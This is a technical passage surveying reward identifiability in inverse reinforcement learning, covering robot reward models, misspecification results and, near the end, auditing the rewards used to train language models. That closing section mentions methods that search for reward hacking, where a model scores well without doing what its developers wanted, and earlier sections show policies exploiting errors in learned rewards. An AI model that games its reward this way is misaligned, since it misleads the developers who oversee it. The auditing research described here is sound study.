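Another way to choose among the rewards that fit is to prefer those with a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies this to a single soft-optimal expert whose reward changes over time, such as an animal that explores, then looks for water, then goes home. Without further assumptions, each time step has its own reward, much as each task does in the multi-task problem.

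The first assumption is sparsity, here meaning that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes. In a 5 by 5 grid with five true changes, the algorithm found all five from 8 million trajectories, but only 1.1 on average from 200,000. With less data, the estimate of the expert's policy is less certain, so a reward with fewer changes can fit.

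The second assumption, low rank, is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the method has to discover. The learned reward led to nearly optimal behaviour in grids with new walls or with squares that were hard to leave. In both kinds of grid, it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward better than two earlier methods did.

One could similarly use sparsity to separate the shared reward from unknown task rewards, by choosing the split in which the task rewards are zero in as many states as possible. This seems reasonable if each task has a single goal and the goals are in different places. But if every recorded task ended at the same charging station, the reward for reaching it would become part of the shared reward, and the robot would head for the charger in every new task.

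## Discriminators trained to tell tasks apart: few-shot robot learning in 2026

Separating out a shared reward relies on what tasks have in common, whereas other discriminators learn from how tasks differ. They treat demonstrations of other tasks as examples of what not to do. This gives a robot much more data about a new task than the few demonstrations of that task alone, but it also changes what the learned reward means.

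In *Generalize and Guide*, Ziyi Liu and Grace Zhang study a robot that has between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 of each of several related tasks. The robot can practise the new task but not the others. Their discriminator d(τ,s,a) takes a state, an action and, in place of a task label, a whole demonstration τ. It estimates the probability that an expert at the task shown in τ produced that state and action.

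### What the ideal classifier computes

In a positive example, the demonstration and the state-action pair come from the same task. In a negative example, the pair comes from an expert at another task or from the learner. If the three sources have equal weight, the discriminator maximises

E_same[log d] + E_other[log(1 − d)] + E_learner[log(1 − d)].

As in the analysis of GAIL, let p and q be the expert's and the learner's frequencies for a state-action pair, and let o be the average frequency among the other tasks' experts. The negatives now have frequency o + q instead of q, so the same calculation gives

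d = p/(p + o + q).

This follows Liu and Zhang's description in words, but their printed formula swaps log d and log(1 − d) throughout. Maximising the printed formula would make d high for the learner and the other tasks, even though Liu and Zhang use d as a reward. Minimising it would also fail, because it falls without limit as d approaches 0 or 1. The slip may come from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, whose formula has the same form but uses D for the probability that the learner produced the pair, and log D as a cost.

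### Distinctive steps and valuable steps

Once the learner matches the expert, q equals p and the ideal score is p/(2p + o). This score is 1/2 for a step that no other expert takes and 1/3 for a step equally common in the other tasks. Reaching may be essential to opening a drawer, but it scores lower than pulling the handle if experts at other tasks reach in the same way. The score measures how distinctive a step is of the task, which can differ from how valuable the step is.

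The effect is easiest to see when the discriminator isn't trained on the learner's samples. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) introduced DVD (Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator), which is trained to judge whether two videos show the same task. Liu and Zhang based their discriminator on DVD. DVD's only negative examples are videos of other tasks, so the corresponding ideal score for a state-action pair is p/(p + o).

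In the two-state example, task 1 rewards R and task 2 rewards L. Let task 3 reward R twice as much as task 1 does. The score for task 1 depends on which of them supplies the negatives:

| Step | Score with task 2 as the negative | Score with task 3 as the negative |
|---|---|---|
| "right" in R | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| "left" in R | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| "right" in L | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| "left" in L | 0.27 | 0.66 |

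With task 2 as the negative, an agent that maximises the score goes to R and stays there, as it should. With task 3 as the negative, it goes to L and stays there, although task 1 gives no reward in L. This happens because the task 3 expert visits R even more often than the task 1 expert, so time in L distinguishes task 1 from task 3. The scores in the first column can also fail when the dynamics change. If somebody swaps the buttons, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 ends up in L, because the score also rewards pressing "right".

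Adding the learner's samples as negatives limits this error but doesn't remove it. If the learner simply maximises its average score, training settles when the average of q and o equals p, because the negatives as a whole then look like the expert. The learner's frequencies are therefore

q = 2p − o,

provided that this is nowhere negative and the tasks share their dynamics. With task 3 as the negative, the learner spends 51% of its time in R, compared with the expert's 62%. With task 2 as the negative, the formula gives a negative frequency for pressing "left" in L, so the learner never does that, and it spends 79% of its time in R. In both cases, it exaggerates the difference between its own task and the other one. GAIL has no such bias in principle, because its only negatives come from the learner.

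### The distance term

The score d is close to zero wherever the expert rarely goes, so it gives little guidance to a learner that has strayed. Liu and Zhang therefore train a second function, δ(s), to estimate how far a state is from the nearest expert state. It is zero at expert states and can exceed its value at the next state by at most 0.001. Within these limits, training makes δ as large as possible on the states the learner visits. If the shortest route back takes 50 steps, δ is 0.05. The full reward is

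d(τ,s,a) + λ(δ(s) − δ(s')),

with λ = 100. Each step back towards the expert's states earns at most 0.1, but a step away can cost much more. A robot that drops a block and needs 40 steps to recover loses 4 at once. Liu and Zhang suggest that this penalty for costly mistakes helps in block stacking.

If γ = 1 and δ is fixed, the second term is potential-based shaping with Φ = −λδ, so it carries no information about what the expert wants. If γ is below 1, the term equals shaping plus a penalty of (1 − γ)λδ(s'). At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.05 per step when the learner is 50 steps away from demonstrated states, which mildly favours staying near them. A time limit has a similar effect even at γ = 1, because the terms then add up to λ times δ at the start minus δ at the end, and the learner can influence where it ends.

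In practice δ also changes during training, partly because Liu and Zhang relabel a learner's state as an expert state when d exceeds 0.8 or 0.9. An ideal d exceeds 0.8 only where p is more than four times o + q. If the discriminator is accurate, relabelling should therefore become rare as the learner comes to match the expert.

### Nine tasks with few demonstrations

Liu and Zhang tested the method, which they call MPG, on a maze, block stacking and seven tasks from FactorWorld, a version of Meta-World with varying positions of the arm, table and objects. They ran each method five times per task. The table gives Liu and Zhang's success rates, averaged over the nine tasks:

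| Method | Use of the other tasks' demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | Positives for their own task, negatives for the rest | 81.2% |
| Cloning conditioned on a demonstration | Training data for the policy | 40.7% |
| Plain cloning | None | 37.2% |
| GAIL | Negatives | 35.9% |
| Multi-task adversarial IRL | As in MPG | 26.1% |
| DVD | As in MPG, but with a fixed reward | 14.6% |
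| PEMIRL | Meta-training, with access to the other environments | 11.0% |

MPG had the highest average on every task except the maze, where a method that rewards progress towards the goal reached 96.0% and MPG 94.1%. Its average lead over the best baseline for each task was 24.7 percentage points, but the lead varied by task. On locking a door, MPG averaged 57.6% and the best baseline 52.0%, with a 95% interval of about 32 points on either side of MPG's figure.

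PEMIRL had to learn every task within the same training budget, and it was the only method that did not start from a cloned policy. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about what its reward identifies.

Of the other methods in the table that learn a reward, only MPG beat plain cloning, although all of them started from a cloned policy and kept a cloning term in their loss. With few demonstrations, training on an inaccurate reward can make a policy worse. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG's lead narrowed. It averaged 85% over five tasks, compared with 70% for cloning, GAIL and SQIL, which gives expert steps a reward of 1 and all others 0.

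Each part of MPG's reward helped on its own, and the combination worked best. In most environments, removing the other tasks' demonstrations reduced performance to about the level of the distance term alone, so the discriminator's contribution comes mainly from the other tasks. But this removes both the negative examples, which stop the discriminator from ignoring τ and accepting any expert's behaviour, and positive examples that show how one demonstration relates to expert behaviour from other starting positions. The positive examples could explain much of the benefit. Adding the distance term to GAIL improved performance on three of five tasks, so that term is useful even without other tasks.

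Increasing the number of other tasks from two to four improved block stacking, but going from four to eight did not, and extra tasks made almost no difference to lever pulling. The formula for d suggests that more tasks could help by reducing the effect of a single overlap. If the learner matches the expert, a step that the target shares with one other task scores 0.40 when there are two other tasks and 0.47 when there are eight, close to the 0.50 for a unique step. A step that all the tasks share scores 0.33 however many tasks there are.

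### Why a fixed reward is easier to exploit

DVD did much better in the experiments Chen and colleagues designed it for. They trained it on robot videos and clips of people doing everyday actions, then gave it one human video of the desired task. The robot sampled action sequences, predicted a video for each and carried out the sequence whose video DVD scored highest. On three simulated tasks absent from training, success rose from 33% with robot videos alone to 55% when clips of nine human tasks were added, then fell to 46% with twelve. A real robot in a new setting succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at an unseen task when DVD had trained on clips of six human tasks as well as robot videos, compared with 6 of 20 when it had trained on robot videos alone.

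Liu and Zhang adapted DVD to judge single state-action pairs, trained it for 200 steps, froze it and used it as a reward for reinforcement learning. They attribute the 14.6% success rate to the policy exploiting errors in this fixed reward. They don't measure the exploitation directly, and the adaptation or the short training may also have lowered the success rate. But their explanation is consistent with the formula p/(p + o), which is undefined in states that no expert at any task ever visits, because p and o are both zero there. The network's score in those states is an extrapolation, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards states where the score happens to be high. A planner that chooses among a limited number of predicted sequences has fewer chances to find such states.

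In MPG, the learner's samples close this gap. If the learner finds an undeserved high score, its visits raise q there, and the next discriminator update lowers d. But the reward then depends on the learner it trained with. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that nobody can reuse it to train a new policy from scratch, so it suits imitation but not transfer.

### General-purpose rewards from language and video

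Recent reward models for robots are meant for reuse, so they stay fixed while a policy trains. They take a video and a written instruction as input, and their training data includes pairs in which the two don't match. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used many such pairs to train its model to reject irrelevant instructions.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, start from recordings that mostly show success. They replace each video's instruction with a wrong or nearly correct one, and cut successful videos short to imitate partial progress. Their models grade whole episodes from 1 to 5. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

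In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The model predicts progress at every frame, and its training target is zero throughout any video of the wrong task. Steps shared between tasks therefore lose reward here too, because when the first frames could belong to either the right or a wrong task, the best prediction lies between the true progress and zero. Without the wrong-task examples, the model was worse at ranking failed, partial and successful attempts in new scenes, and its rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

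Liang and colleagues used both models to improve a real robot's policy for moving a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. During training, RoboReward produced 45 false positives, often when the robot had moved the wrong object, while Robometer produced none.

### Success and errors can rise together

Robometer's errors appear when the wrong object looks more like the right one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained policies on Robometer, on RoboReward and on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. A wrong-object failure means that the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time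 and made this error 14.1% of the time. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer in simulation, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Success rose in both cases, so monitoring the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

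Checking the reward model's overall accuracy would not have revealed it either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise. When the comparison included only wrong-object failures, Robometer scored the success higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in errors with a standard result. If training maximises the reward r minus β times a penalty for departing from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by exp(r/β) and rescales. When β is large, so that training is gentle, the log of an outcome's frequency changes in proportion to

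E[r | outcome] − E[r],

with both averages taken over the initial policy's attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so both outcomes become more common at the expense of the low-scoring failures. An error can therefore grow even if it scores below success, as long as it scores above the attempts it replaces.

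This gives engineers a test to run before training, in which they label the initial policy's attempts, score them and compare the averages. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube, and the rate of that error rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and the error disappeared.

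The choice of negatives probably explains part of the problem. A video of a different task often comes from a different scene, so a model can reject it without learning which of two drawers the instruction refers to. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. They recommend negatives that show the same action on another object in the same scene. RoboReward's nearly correct instructions come closer to this, but they did not prevent this error.

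Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without retraining the model. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, re-rendered the images and scored those instead. Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

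Like leaving the action out of a reward, this repair works by removing information, on the assumption that the information doesn't matter. The new images hide everything the robot did to unnamed objects, including any damage. A robot trained on this reward to fetch a cup would lose no reward for knocking over the glass beside it, even if every human demonstrator took care to avoid it.

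## Wrong assumptions about the expert, and what each use of a reward requires

Every inference so far requires knowing how the expert turns a reward into actions. The observer assumes the expert is soft-optimal and knows the temperature and discount factor. When the expert is a real person, the observer has to guess all of these, and the demonstrations often fit several guesses equally well.

In task 1 of the two-state example, the expert presses "right" 62% of the time, which means log-odds of 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, and q is the extra reward for being in R, the log-odds equal γq/λ. The observer therefore infers q = 0.5λ/γ, and the answer changes with the assumed model:

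| Assumed model of the expert | Inferred extra reward for being in R |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, λ = 1, γ = 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft-optimal, λ = 2, γ = 0.5 | 2 |
| Soft-optimal, λ = 1, γ = 0.25 | 2 |
| Minimises reward, λ = 1, γ = 0.5 | −1 |

All four rows reproduce the demonstrations exactly. They also predict the same behaviour when somebody swaps the buttons, so observing the expert in that second environment doesn't distinguish them. It does rule out an expert with γ = 0, who cares only about the immediate reward and would keep pressing "right" after the swap.

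People also take more care over some tasks than others, so the temperature may vary with the label. Earlier, an expert who pressed "right" 73% of the time in a third task seemed to care twice as much about R as in task 1. An expert who cared equally in both tasks, but had a temperature of 0.5 in the third, would press "right" just as often. If the temperature varies, each task has its own unknown scale as well as its own constant. For 20 tasks, even a state-only reward then leaves 40 numbers undetermined instead of 20.

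### Goals and rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy exactly and looks for pairs of planner and reward that produce it.

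Every reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore its input and output the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward. Whatever policy an agent meant to help the person follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. In the two-state example, an agent that splits its time evenly incurs half of the largest possible loss whether the person likes R or L, and any other split does worse in one of the two cases.

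The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Take a driver who brakes at every yellow light. A sensible account might be that the driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, plans fairly well and overestimates some risks. But these accounts also fit:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner outputs this behaviour whatever the reward.
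- The driver gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they in fact take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The driver gets a reward of −1 for whatever action they in fact take, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each account in the list adds only a few lines to a description of the policy, so it is close to the minimum length. The sensible account is probably longer, because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally and call it a conjecture. They point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that even the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values.

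Their argument about reversed rewards doesn't need the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who seeks R from one who hates R and consistently fails to avoid it. More environments or tasks don't help, because the two behave identically in all of them.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the three accounts above, but it doesn't exclude an account that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

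### Ways to narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The result is a serious problem for the few observers who start without any.

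For example, knowing the reward in one task reveals something about the planner. Suppose the observer knows that q = 1 in task 1, perhaps because the expert was paid for time spent in R. The observer can then infer from the 62% that the expert seeks reward and that γ/λ = 0.5. If the expert approaches task 2 in the same way, pressing "right" 38% of the time there implies q = −1, and the observer does not need to know γ and λ separately. This inference fails if the expert takes more care in one task than in the other.

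Researchers have also tried to make the model of the expert more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews methods that model risk aversion or hyperbolic discounting, where people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert caused large errors in the learned reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the model of the expert from data before learning the reward, but found this difficult in practice.

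Inspecting an expert's decision process can help distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite rewards lead to the same call, but through calculations that use different information. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could therefore tell them apart, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest.

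### Measuring the error in a reward

Judging how much a wrong assumption matters requires a measure of the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Euclidean distance doesn't work because it doesn't reflect how rewards rank policies. A reward and its double can be far apart even though they rank policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together even though they rank all policies in opposite order.

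*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two rewards with the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance. STARC first considers all rewards that differ from a given reward only by potential-based shaping, or by a change across possible next states that preserves the average for each state and action. It Takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length and divides it by that length. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is at most 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

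In the two-state example, list the rewards for "left" in L, "right" in L, "left" in R and "right" in R. The true reward for task 1 is (0, 0, 1, 1), and a reward of 0.5 for pressing "right" is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). In the original environment, both reduce to (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3), so their distance is 0. After the buttons are swapped, the true reward reduces to (0.1, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1) and the button reward to exactly the negative of that, so their distance is 1. The same calculation for the rewards that fitted task 1 earlier gives:

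| Extra reward for pressing "right" | Extra reward for being in R | Distance from the true reward before the swap | Distance after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A distance of 0 in the training environment is therefore no evidence that a reward will transfer. Testing for transfer requires computing the distance in the new environment, which requires knowing its dynamics and the discount factor. STARC also ignores scale, so the reward in the last row has a distance of 0 after the swap, even though it made the learner overshoot earlier. An older measure, EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021), also ignores shaping and scale, but Skalse and Abate argue against using it for this kind of analysis.

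### How small errors in the model become large errors in the reward

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the wrong temperature for a soft-optimal expert still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly. But if the observer assumes that the expert always takes a best action, any error in that assumption removes this guarantee.

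They also study the Boltzmann-rational model, which is easy to confuse with the soft-optimal one. Like a soft-optimal expert, a Boltzmann-rational expert prefers better actions, but it judges each action as if only best actions would follow. An observer who assumes this model learns a reward with the right optimal policies if the expert's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones. A soft-optimal expert may not meet this condition. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten actions worth 0. Ignoring discounting and with λ = 1, the randomness bonus makes the second room worth log 10 = 2.3, so the expert chooses it 79% of the time. The observer would conclude that the second room contains the larger reward.

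None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong. The later paper by Skalse and Abate shows that even an arbitrarily small error in either one can result in a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more between the true and learned rewards.

The cause is shaping with a large potential. Suppose the observer of task 1 believes that γ is 0.49 when it is 0.5. A reward of 49.5 for pressing "right" and −100 for being in R fits the demonstrations under that belief, since 49.5 − 0.49 × 100 = 0.5. At the true discount factor, the sum is 49.5 − 50 = −0.5, so the inferred preference reverses to "left" and the STARC distance is 1.

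Suppose the observer is wrong about the dynamics and believes the buttons always work, when they fail 1% of the time. If the reward may depend on the next state, the observer's data place no limit on the reward for pressing "right" and ending up in L, because the observer believes this can't happen. A reward of −1,000 there would contribute −10 per press on average, which is far larger in magnitude than anything else in the example.

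These are worst cases, and an observer can avoid many of them by restricting the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, an observer who believes γ is 0.49 infers q = 0.5/0.49 ≈ 1.02, which is almost correct. Skalse and Abate mention restrictions as a possible way to avoid their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. If the expert dislikes pressing one of the buttons, the true reward also depends on the action, so an observer who assumes a state-only reward would again infer the wrong one.

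Small errors in the observed policy can have an equally large effect, because rewards at a STARC distance close to 1 can produce almost identical policies. The task 1 expert presses "right" 50.25% of the time if q is 0.02 and 49.75% of the time if q is −0.02, so the observer needs roughly 150,000 presses to be confident about the sign of q. STARC probably overstates the harm here, because it treats getting the sign wrong as a maximal error even though the expert hardly cares where the agent goes.

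### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

An observer can set a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs instead of assuming a precise model of the demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a bound ε_k and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator k collects at most ε_k less than the best policy. Each bound can only remove rewards, so adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of candidates.

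In the two-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state, is never negative, and sums to 1 across L and R. The true reward is 1 in R and 0 in L. One demonstrator spends 62% of the time in R, and the observer knows that this demonstrator loses at most 0.4 per step. If the reward were higher in L than in R by x, the demonstrator would lose 0.62x per step, so x can be at most 0.65. Another demonstrator spends 90% of the time in R and loses at most 0.1 per step, which lowers the limit on x to 0.11.

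Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the candidate rewards can approach the set of rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This requires tight bounds and demonstrations that cover enough alternatives for every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's bound. Under similar conditions, fitting a soft-optimal model to each demonstrator or ranking the demonstrators can leave a fixed error however good the data are, partly because likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often.

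But the bounds are assumptions about rationality. If the observer had declared a loss of at most 0.3 for the first demonstrator, whose true loss is 0.38, the method would have excluded the true reward. A constant reward also satisfies every bound, so the observer needs another criterion to choose a useful reward from the set.

### Four uses of a learned reward

Whether any of these errors matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats the data as sufficient for a use when their ambiguity lies within that use's tolerance. Formally, let f(r) be the unlimited data that a reward r would produce, and g(r) the result someone wants to compute from r. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

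If the data are too ambiguous, processing them therefore cannot help, because anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. Adding another kind of data helps if each kind rules out rewards that the other leaves open. For example, the paper shows that people's comparisons of short pieces of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible step. But this requires people to make mistakes with exactly the assumed probabilities, so it again depends on a model of how they choose.

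Labelled demonstrations from soft-optimal experts identify the rewards up to one arbitrary potential per task. If the temperature is unknown, each task's reward also has an arbitrary positive scale.

**Imitation in the same environment** works despite all of this. It works even with a wrong model of the expert, as long as the learner is trained with the same wrong model. An observer who assumes λ = 2 infers q = 2, and a learner with that reward and a temperature of 2 presses "right" 62% of the time, as the expert does, because the errors cancel. With a temperature of 1, the learner presses "right" 73% of the time. An engineer who wants the learner to outperform the expert also has to know whether the expert seeks or avoids reward.

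**Training under new dynamics** allows much less ambiguity in the reward. The potentials have to be constant, unless the new environment computes the shaping from the state actually reached. Rewards that depend on the next state add another problem. Suppose "right" reaches R 80% of the time in training. Raising the reward for reaching R by 1 and lowering the reward for slipping to L by 4 leaves the average unchanged, so the demonstrations cannot reveal the change. If somebody then repairs the button so that "right" always reaches R, every press earns an extra 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that, for such rewards, if an action's outcome probabilities change, its average reward in the new environment can take any value.

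A wrong discount factor can also cause errors here, even with a state-only reward. If the true values are γ = 0.5 and q = 1, an observer who believes γ = 0.25 infers q = 2, because both pairs of values make a visit to R one step away worth 0.5. A visit two steps away is worth 0.25 to the expert but only 0.125 to a learner trained under the observer's belief, so the expert would accept a penalty of 0.2 to make that visit and the learner would not.

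The dynamics can also include other people. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, give the example of a wildlife agency that infers what poachers want from how they respond to patrols. If the rangers never change their patrol policy, several rewards may explain the poachers' behaviour equally well but call for different patrols. They prove that in some games no amount of data from a fixed policy removes the resulting loss. If the rangers vary their patrols to test the poachers, the loss can shrink roughly as 1/√K after K interactions, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

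Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that if drivers slow each other down, predicting the effect of a toll or a closed road also requires a model of congestion, which no individual's reward contains.

**Combining tasks** can mean choosing between them or adding their rewards. Choosing the task with the higher value depends on the arbitrary constants in the rewards, as in the household robot example. Adding the rewards, so that one agent pursues both tasks at once, requires less. In the training environment, the sum of two shaping terms is another shaping term, so the learned sum has the same optimal policy as the true sum, whatever the potentials are.

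Adding the rewards from different tasks still requires their scales to match. Suppose one agent should pursue tasks 1 and 2 together. The true rewards for being in R are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the agent should be indifferent between L and R. If the expert's temperature was 1 in task 1 and 0.5 in task 2, but the observer assumes 1 for both, the observer infers rewards of 1 and −2. An agent trained on their sum then stays in L permanently, only because the expert acted less randomly in task 2.

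**Reading the reward as the expert's goals** leaves almost no room for wrong assumptions about the expert. The expert might like R, like the "right" button, or be trying to avoid R and failing. These explanations can all fit the same behaviour, so a good imitation is no evidence for any one of them. To make a claim about the expert's goals, the observer has to defend the assumed model of the expert as well as the inferred reward.

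### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Several groups have tried this last use on language models, where the expert is itself a trained system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce text o that scores highly under a reward R(o), with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, the formula that Luo and colleagues used for robot policies rearranges to

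R(o) = β log(π_trained(o|prompt)/π_original(o|prompt)) + a constant for each prompt.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities therefore knows the reward up to β and these constants. The prompt serves as a task label, since the model does not control it. If the reward depends only on the text produced, as in the experiments below, text that can follow several prompts links those prompts' constants. Stopping training early can look much like using a larger β.

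In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether IRL could recover a known reward. They trained two small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from its original version, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher.

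The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Retraining the smaller model on its inferred reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% with the real reward. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference. This is good evidence that the inferred reward supports imitation, but sorting the text by toxicity to form the pairs had already supplied part of the answer. An auditor who did not know that the training targeted toxicity would not know to sort the text this way.

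Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of those for the smaller model performed similarly well but assigned different rewards. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Part of this difference may be an added constant, which changes no decision. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the ambiguity as a strength, because the rewards reflect different human preferences and an engineer can choose among them. That makes sense for someone who needs a reward for further training, but it is less helpful in an audit, where the goal is to find the reward the developers actually used.

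Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat the ambiguity as uncertainty to measure. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of text features, start from a normal distribution over the weights, and update that distribution in rounds with pairs of outputs from the trained and original models. They take a narrowing of the distribution from round to round as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. They also retrain the original model on the average inferred reward and report reductions in toxicity comparable to those from the real reward.

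The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks. The likelihood depends only on the product of the weights and a temperature, so fixing the temperature sets the scale of the weights by assumption. The method also approximates the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. In a simplified calculation with normal distributions and a starting variance of 1 for each weight, data that reduce the reported variances to 0.01 leave the exact variances at 0.50, because the data do not reduce the uncertainty about the difference between the weights.

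*Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates the fitting on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. These pairs can rule out more candidate rewards than easy pairs can, but they cannot distinguish two rewards that predict the same behaviour on every pair. *IR³* (2026) fits a separate reward network and searches it for features associated with reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. This network may be easier to inspect than the language model's own probabilities, but it contains no more information about the original objective, except what the designers' assumptions add.

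More data could come from the training process. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compares versions of a model saved during training and explains the changes as a weighted combination of a few objectives written in plain language. This helps separate what the reward reinforced from habits the model already had. But the order in which behaviours appear probably also depends on how easy they are to learn, so the auditor needs to model the training algorithm as well as how the finished model chooses its words.
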